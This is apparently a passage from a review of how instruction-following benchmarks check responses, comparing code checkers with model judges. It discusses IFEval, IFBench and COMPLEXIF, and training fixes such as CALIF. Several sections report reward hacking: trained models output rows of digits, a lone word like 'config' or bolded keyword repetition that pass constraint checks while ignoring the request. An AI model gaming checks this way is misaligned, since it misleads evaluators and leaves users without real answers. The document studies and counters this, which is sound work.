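A majority vote over several runs helps somewhat. In Wen and colleagues' test, a vote of five runs raised GLM-4.6's correlation with human rankings from 0.42 to 0.48, and more runs brought no further gain. Switching off the model's reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.28. A five-run vote costs five times as much as a single run and can't correct the judge when it misreads a rule in most runs.

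### Sorting constraints between code and a judge

If code is better at counting and model judges are better at assessing meaning, the obvious design uses both. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a model judge to check all others.

They first tried the rule on a test that requires picking the better of two responses. (This test is unrelated to the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues, though both are called IFBench.) When the worse response broke a formal constraint, code picked the better one 61% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, did so 32% of the time. When the violation concerned style or content, code was right 13% of the time and the judge 48%. Using code for formal constraints and the judge for style and content therefore gave 61% and 48%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the scores below 50% probably mean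 that the test gives no credit when a method rates both responses the same.

Peng and colleagues then used the combination as a training reward, on about 22,000 prompts averaging 6.2 constraints each. A model wrote the code for each formal constraint in advance, and the researchers checked it by hand. During training, the code determined whether a response met all its formal constraints, and the judge decided whether it met all the others. The reward was the average of these two results, each 0 or 1.

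The table shows how the trained model did with different rewards. Multi-IF extends IFEval to conversations with several turns, and CFBench covers a broader range of constraints.

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| before this training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| code for formal constraints, QwQ-32B for the rest | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
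| QwQ-32B for the rest, formal constraints unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| code for formal constraints, the rest unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| code for formal constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for the rest | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |

On IFEval, replacing the code with the judge lowered the score by only 2.8 points, whereas changing the judge from QwQ-32B to Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason first, lowered it by 7.6. Choosing a good judge thus mattered more than having code. Code alone scored lowest on all three benchmarks, probably because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were not formal, so the code didn't check them. Surprisingly, the judge's half of the reward also helped on IFEval, which contains only formal constraints.

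The sorting rule groups constraints by topic, which doesn't always determine how they can be checked. "Keep it short" is about length but gives no number. "Lay it out like a formal letter" is about format, but checking it requires someone to recognise a formal letter. An acrostic is easy to check with code but doesn't clearly belong to length, format or keywords, so the rule may send it to the judge. A better test is whether two programmers who had seen only the prompt would write checks that agreed.

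Mislabelling constraints can make a checker reject good responses. When Su and colleagues ran NSVIF on GPT-4o mini, it found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 prompts but mislabelled at least one in 508. It often treated a topic as a formal constraint and wrote code that looked for a keyword. An essay about schools could then fail a rule to write about education because it never used the word "education". NSVIF passed only a quarter of the responses that followed their prompts. It still gave more correct verdicts than the plain judge using the same model (60% against 54%), but only because that judge passed nearly everything.

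Other constraints need both a program and a judge. Lee and colleagues gave 64 of their 653 constraints (10%) more than one label because checking them took more than one kind of test. For "Give three examples of mammals", a benchmark builder can have code count the items and a judge decide whether each is a mammal. For "make the second paragraph formal", code can extract the paragraph and pass only that to the judge, but if it extracts the wrong paragraph, the judge will assess the wrong text.

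A builder can test the sorting by labeling a sample of constraints by hand and comparing those labels with the sorter's. For doubtful constraints, the builder can run both the program and the model judge, then read the cases where they disagree.

### Judges that run code

A judge that can write and run its own code makes some of this sorting unnecessary. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one called TIR-Judge in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. It reasons about a response, writes and runs a Python program, reads the result and continues, using up to three programs per verdict. To earn the full reward in training, the judge had to reach the correct verdict, use the right output format and write code that ran without errors. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, it also had to avoid running code, so that it would learn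 when code would not help.

Across seven benchmarks, TIR-Judge did better than judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. The benchmarks include tasks such as mathematics and programming, so these gains don't measure the benefit for text constraints alone.

A judge that writes new code for every response may also change what counts as a word each time. It might split one essay at spaces and count runs of letters in the next. For a benchmark, it is safer to have the model write the code once per constraint, as Peng and colleagues did, and then to review the code and reuse it for every response.

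### Two kinds of constraint in one benchmark

*COMPLEXIF*, from November 2026, uses either a program or a model judge for each check. Half of the benchmark consists of program-checked tasks built from IFBench. In the other half, each task comes with a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks about a fifth of the criteria, such as whether a tweet contains an emoji, and a model judge checks the rest. In both halves, only the final response counts.

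| | Program-checked half | Rubric half |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Constraints or criteria | 2,132 | 10,003 |
| Best prompt-level score | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% |
| Average constraint-level score, 14 models | 37.5% | 90.6% |

The IFBench constraints were hard by design, while many of the criteria describe ordinary requests, such as keeping a playful tone, so the bottom row does not show that models are better at meaning than at form. The judges' leniency may also account for some of the gap.

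Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that the 14 models rank in nearly the same order on both halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Much of the agreement comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. Among the five proprietary models, the correlation is only 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 is third of the five on formal constraints and first on the rubric, while Gemini 3.5 Flash drops from second to fourth. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer choosing between the leading models would need both scores.

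Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage in the rubric half. It wrote the criteria and the user's side of each conversation, and the researchers kept only the tasks it could pass. It was also one of the three judges whose verdicts they averaged. The selection of tasks might explain its lead, but the judging doesn't, because the model also came first under the other two judges.

The choice of judge greatly affected the scores. When judging identical responses, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68% of the rubric tasks on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%. For any one model, the gap between the most lenient judge and the strictest was 5 to 9 points. By comparison, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by 1.8 points. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, but agreed less well on individual criteria. Two judges gave the same verdict 93% to 95% of the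 time, compared with about 85% expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B, another of the judges, favoured its own responses. Their published scores make it less clear whether Claude Opus 4.6 did. It rated its own responses about 8 points higher than the other two judges did, compared with an average of 5 points higher across all 14 models. It also rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses about 8 points higher. This could be a preference for related models, or Claude's responses may have had features on which the judges disagree.

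Two responses in the paper show why a program and a model judge can't replace each other. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a poem in which each sentence began with the last word of the sentence before. One sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the program failed it. A program that split words at hyphens would have passed it, and a judge might have overlooked the difference. In the other, a prompt gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a social media adviser whose knowledge ended in early 2023 and told it to admit this limit. When asked about trends in June 2024, it confidently described them. The paper prints verdicts from two judges, and both failed the response on that criterion, which no simple program could have done.

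### What each method costs and covers

Programs take little compute and give repeatable results, while model judges are much slower. When Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B as a judge during training, it took about 180 seconds on eight high-end processors to assess 512 responses, about 80% of each training step. A smaller judge cut this time considerably but lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 80.0%.

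However, a benchmark that uses only programs leaves out much of what people ask for. Tone, relevance and truth matter more to most users than whether a text contains exactly five numbers. A model judge can assess all three, although it needs a reliable source to check truth. It can also rate how well a response answers the request, as in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, and Vasileva used one to look for mistakes in a program's verdicts.

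A judge's verdicts are easier to interpret if the report names the exact model and prompt, gives the judge's error rates against human labels for both passes and failures, and includes scores from at least one other judge. If only one judge can be used, the ranking of models is more trustworthy than their scores, except where the scores are close. The judge also has to be able to answer each question from the text it is given. Xu and colleagues scored only the final response, so they removed 462 criteria that asked about earlier turns or the whole conversation.

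The table assigns common constraints on this basis.

| Constraint | Method | What to settle or watch |
|---|---|---|
| number of words, sentences or paragraphs | code | the definition of each unit, stated in the prompt |
| a required or banned word | code | whether plurals and parts of longer words count |
| no commas; all lowercase | code | whether the rule covers greetings and notes |
| valid JSON with given keys | code | whether a code block around it is allowed |
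| a fixed closing phrase | code | whether bold type or a later line breaks the rule |
| response in a given language | code, with a judge for mixed or very short text | names, quotations and borrowed words |
| three examples of mammals | both | code counts the items; the judge decides whether each is a mammal |
| an explanation of at most 50 characters | both | the judge finds the explanation; code measures it; a missing one needs its own rule |
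| a formal tone in one section | both | code extracts the section; the judge reads only that |
| a summary of at most 100 words that covers the main points | both | code counts; the judge needs the source and a list of points |
| tone, persona or intended audience | judge | examples of a pass and a fail; more than one judge |
| no claims beyond the source text | judge | the judge needs the source; verdicts vary between runs |
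| factual accuracy | judge with reference material, or a person | the judge's own knowledge may be wrong or out of date |

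## Testing whether a passing response is a good one

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) describes an IFBench prompt that asked for an explanation, with the single constraint that it include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. When given the same request without the constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation. Three model judges scored the explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the row of digits 2.00.

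The constraint doesn't force a model to give a poor answer made up only of digits, because a good explanation can easily contain five numbers. But the checker only counts the numbers, so it passes both.

Yoon and colleagues then compared frontier models on IFBench. They measured constraint satisfaction with the loose prompt-level score, and response quality with ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. A lack of ability doesn't explain the difference, because all the models answered well when they were given the request without the constraint. Quality fell when the constraint was added, and it fell most in the models with the highest constraint scores.

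The researchers suspect that training explains why some models score high on constraints but low on quality. They point to Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, which show this pattern and whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following. Comparing different companies' models can't prove this, because the models differ in many other ways.

### IFBench and overfitting to IFEval

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench in 2025 because they doubted that high IFEval scores reflected a general skill. Some models with two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, were scoring above 80%. The researchers wrote 58 new constraint types, partly from suggestions by language model users, and kept only those a short program could check.

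| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | end every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | list the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line |
| Count | 9 | write every *n*th word in French |
| Ratio | 5 | keep common words such as "the" below a set share of the text |
| Sentence | 3 | make each sentence a set number of words longer than the one before |
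| Copy | 3 | output only this sentence and ignore all other requests |

The custom constraints are complete tasks. For the others, the researchers added one or two constraints to a real message from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used messages left out of the collection's public release so that models could not have trained on them. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The set has 300 prompts. In a second version of the test, the model sees a request and a response and must rewrite the response to satisfy a constraint.

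Scores on IFBench were far lower than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Before its final training stage, Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types, learning those particular rules rather than how to follow rules in general.

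However, the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Using only words of prime length is harder than avoiding commas, even for someone who has practised neither. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks therefore can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

Experiments that keep the test fixed are better evidence. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. That model consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range or a wider one. In another, adding more of IFEval's types to the training data raised IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. Both results suggest that models partly learn the specific rules they are trained on.

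In a third experiment, leaving out the rules on letter case or format barely lowered the IFEval score. This suggests less overfitting, although the model may have learned those rules in earlier training. Overfitting is still real, but nobody has shown how much of Tülu's 56-point gap it explains. Measuring this would require new constraints about as hard as the old ones, such as a ban on semicolons in place of the ban on commas.

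The best models have since caught up. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. That lead amounts to about one of the company's 294 questions. The higher scores don't settle the argument about overfitting, since developers have had more than a year to train on constraints like these. Responses like DeepSeek's row of digits also receive full credit in these scores.

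### How verdicts become a training reward

Both research groups trained models with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues used eight, and Pyatkin and colleagues 16.
2. The checker gives a verdict on each constraint, and the verdicts become the response's reward. In Yoon and colleagues' version, the reward is the share of constraints that pass.
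3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain tides. Include exactly five numbers." and the model writes four responses.

| Response | Reward | Difference from average |
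|---|---|---|
| an explanation with five numbers | 1 | +0.5 |
| an explanation with four numbers | 0 | −0.5 |
| an explanation with seven numbers | 0 | −0.5 |
| "0 1 2 3 4" | 1 | +0.5 |

Training encourages the digits as much as the successful explanation and discourages the other two explanations. Over many attempts, the digits also receive more reward because they are easier to get right. If a third of the model's explanations contain exactly five numbers and all of its rows of digits do, the digits receive three times as much reward on average. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a higher reward without doing the intended task better.

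Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B in this way on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none from IFBench. In AlpacaEval, shown in the table, a model judge compares one model's answers to ordinary requests with another's.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training on verdicts | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| after | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| after, with a preference reward as well | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

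AlpacaEval's requests don't include IFBench-style constraints, so the training also made ordinary answers worse. Reward hacking may not be the only cause. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* notes that training for one goal after another can make a model forget earlier skills. But Tülu lost only about one point on a mathematics test and two on a general-knowledge test, so any forgetting was selective.

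Some of the trained models' responses were useless. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off. Averaged over these five set-ups, the share of IFBench prompts satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The word constraints, which had been hardest for the models, showed the largest gains and the largest loss of quality. Responses to them also became much shorter.

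Quality dropped by 1.26 points even on prompts that the model passed both before and after training. One of these prompts asked what a piece of code does and banned using any word more than five times. The original model gave a sensible explanation of about 40 words, which the judge rated 7. After training, the model's whole answer was "config", which the judge rated 1. On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality dropped by 2.05 points.

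The same pattern appears in released models. OLMo 3, an open family, includes three pairs of models from just before and just after reinforcement learning. In all three, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

### Adding a preference reward

The obvious remedy is to reward good answers as well. Pyatkin and colleagues used a *reward model*, a separate model trained on human preferences, to rate every response that passed at least one constraint. If $V$ is the reward from the checker and $S$ the rating, the final reward is

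$$
F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}
$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average rating. With one constraint worth one point, a good response that passes earns 2, a poor one that passes earns 0.5, and any response that fails earns 0. A row of digits therefore earns more than a good explanation with one number too many, but much less than a good one that passes.

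This version of Tülu recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that training on verdicts alone had gained on IFBench, and 5 of the 11.1 gained on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its constraint scores as only slightly lower, which understates the drop.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that mixing in a preference reward trades one ability for another without addressing the cause. It instead checks whether a response fulfils the user's intent and uses trip wires to catch shortcuts. *STAIF* (2026) trains on preferences in one stage and on checkable constraints in another.

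### CALIF: a reward based on likelihood

Yoon and colleagues wanted a remedy that needs no second model. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$, the rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,y)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", because the formula omits a factor that is the same for every response. A good response has to satisfy the constraints, which makes $p(c\mid x,y)$ high, and be a likely answer to the request alone, which makes $p(y\mid x)$ high. A reward based only on verdicts ignores $p(y\mid x)$.

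The original model can supply the missing part, because it assigns a probability to each token. CALIF averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the response:

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, averaged −1.50 on its own responses, equivalent to a probability of about 22% per token. After training on verdicts alone, its responses averaged −5.91, or about 0.3% per token, so the original model would hardly ever have answered the requests that way.

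Simply rewarding a higher $\ell$ doesn't work, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. When the researchers tried it, the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the model answers each prompt with its constraints and then the request alone. The software scores both responses as answers to the request alone, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ from the constrained response and an upper bound $\ell_1$ from the unconstrained one. If $r$ is the share of constraints that pass, the reward is

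$$
r_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r+\alpha & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}
$$

A response inside the range that passes nothing gets 0. The main experiments set the bonus $\alpha$ to 0.1. If $\ell_0$ happens to be higher than $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and any response above $\ell_1$ gets 0. For the prompt about tides, with illustrative bounds of −1.5 and −0.9, the rewards might be:

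| Response | Verdict | $\ell$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0 1 2 3 4" | pass | −5.9 | 1 |
| an explanation with five numbers | pass | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| an explanation with seven numbers | fail | −1.1 | 0 |
| one sentence with a number in it, repeated five times | pass | −0.4 | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another. Once most of them pass, the bonus is the main difference left in their rewards.

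The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes.

| Reward | IFBench prompts satisfied | Quality | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| verdicts alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The model shortens its answers as before if the lower bound is removed, and writes longer, worse ones if the upper bound is removed. Yoon and colleagues also tried strengthening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. When the penalty was strong enough to restore the original quality, the constraint score was only 23.0%.

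Across all five set-ups, CALIF passed on 34.64% of prompts, with a quality of 4.59. It kept slightly more than two fifths of the gain from training on verdicts alone, without losing quality. The models also did better on other instruction-following tests, which use model judges and include requirements on meaning. CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while training on verdicts alone beat them on 14.

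The researchers also compared CALIF with a bonus for responses that a model judge rated above average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu scored slightly higher for quality with the bonus than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but satisfied fewer prompts (26.9% against 29.8%). Part of the difference in quality may be artificial, because the training judge and the final judge used the same instructions.

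CALIF does more to preserve quality than to improve it. An average of 4.59 out of 10 is still poor, and the method assumes that the original model already answers the request well. It also works poorly with constraints that make any text look strange. For example, a response with no spaces is an unlikely answer to any request, however good its content. If the original model ignores the constraint and writes normally, its response sets a lower bound that no compliant response is likely to reach, so the bonus can't help.

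### Giving unusable text a zero

A benchmark can also apply a *quality gate*, a minimum standard that a response must meet before any constraint counts. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic language models, describes one in Arabic IFEval, which adapts IFEval's prompts and adds rules specific to Arabic, such as rules on vowel marks. A response gets zero if it is in the wrong language, is incoherent or repeats itself excessively, even if it passes every stated constraint. With this gate, the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 fully satisfied 62.87% of the Arabic prompts.

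Such a gate would stop gibberish like the flower-shop response, which is nothing but repetition. It would probably let an empty answer like "config" through, since a single English word is neither repetitive nor in the wrong language. A program can easily measure language and repetition, but assessing coherence usually takes a judge.

A gate also changes what the score means. If a model's score falls by five points, readers can't tell whether the model broke more constraints or answered more often in English. The builder should publish the gate's rejection rate alongside the score.

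### Quality loss under simple bans

Some loss of quality occurs even without training on verdicts. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work. They added simple rules, including "Do not use any commas in your response" and bans on colons, bullet points or the word "the". For each model, a model judge compared the answers given with and without added rules and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

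Every model became less thorough, by 17% for Mistral 7B and 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B with GPT-4o as the judge. Size didn't help, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more thoroughness than Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reports compliance for two models, and both obeyed the rules about 95% of the time, so a checker would have recorded a success.

Even a rule about the opening words can make a model's answers less thorough. When researchers told Qwen 2.5 to leave out openings such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. More natural rules, such as keeping a professional tone, also led to less thorough answers.

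Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs of responses without knowing which was which. They found losses of 17%, 27% and 47% for the three models they rated, close to GPT-4o's figures. They also marked down content more than readability, which suggests they weren't just reacting to awkward prose.

Another of the paper's measures probably overstates the damage. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unconstrained answer and found only half of them in the constrained one. But a model that answers the same question twice will choose somewhat different facts, and the paper doesn't report how many claims two unconstrained answers share. Mistral's answers without bullet points were 5% longer than its normal ones but contained only 59% of the original claims, so many of the missing claims may have been replaced rather than lost.

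Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the models can write good answers under these rules but don't plan them. To test this, they had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to obey the rule. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of its normal length this way, compared with 49% when it saw the rule from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. The test used only ten questions and two bans, and it measured length rather than quality. In the paper's example, Qwen's rewrite without "the" keeps the detail but has ungrammatical phrases like "prompting immune system to identify".

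None of the seven models is recent, and the study didn't include models that reason at length before answering. Such models may lose less, since they can revise a draft. The evidence for frontier models comes from Yoon and colleagues' comparison, which used harder constraints.

### How far to trust the quality ratings

All the quality scores on IFBench come from model judges. The scores for frontier models are averages across three judges, but those in the training experiments come mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol.

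The judging prompt, which Yoon and colleagues took from the IFBench paper, includes an instruction to consider how well the response "conforms to the constraints", but the judge is given only the request, without the constraints. An answer with an emoji after every sentence or a French word in every line will look odd without that context, so the judge may mark it down for following the rule. The prompt also rewards depth, which puts any short answer at a disadvantage.

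This flaw could favour CALIF over training on verdicts alone, because models that satisfy fewer constraints produce fewer oddities. But it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Among prompts that went from fail to pass, where every final response obeys the rule, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with verdicts alone. An odd format also doesn't explain a rating of 1 for "config".

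Rating responses one at a time can also hide a loss of quality, because a thin but accurate answer looks fine until it is compared with a fuller one. In the study of simple bans, a judge rating each of Llama's responses on its own found a drop of 3.5%, but the same judge found a drop of 23.4% when it saw both versions. Yoon and colleagues did run one direct comparison, between CALIF and training on verdicts alone. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's response in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and the other in 222, with the rest tied.

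Some constraints leave no room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or the constraint. Yet one of their constraints is to output a given sentence and ignore all other requests, and another is to repeat the request without answering it. A response that follows either one perfectly deserves the lowest quality rating. The copy category, which includes both, has only three of the 58 constraint types, or about 5%. If prompts were spread evenly over the types and each copy prompt lowered quality by eight points, the average would fall by about 0.4, compared with the 1.55-point drop that Yoon and colleagues measured.

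Many other constraints leave only a little room for a good response. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice. Even the best such recipe will be worse than a normal one because of what the prompt requires, so the unconstrained answer is too high a standard. A fairer standard is the best passing answer found by collecting responses from several models or asking a person to write one. If nobody can produce a useful answer that passes, the prompt shouldn't count towards quality.

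The judge should also see the constraint and be told to rate how well the response serves the request within it. People can then check a sample of the ratings. A builder can choose which passing responses to read first by comparing their length with that of the model's unconstrained answers and looking for repeated phrases. Neither check needs a judge, and together they would flag "config", the row of digits and the flower-shop response.

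The most useful figure to publish is the share of responses that pass every constraint and also answer the request adequately. Suppose one model passes on 80 of 100 prompts but answers only 40 of those adequately, while another passes on 65 and answers 58 of those adequately. The first model leads by 15 points on the checker's score but trails by 18 on the combined score.
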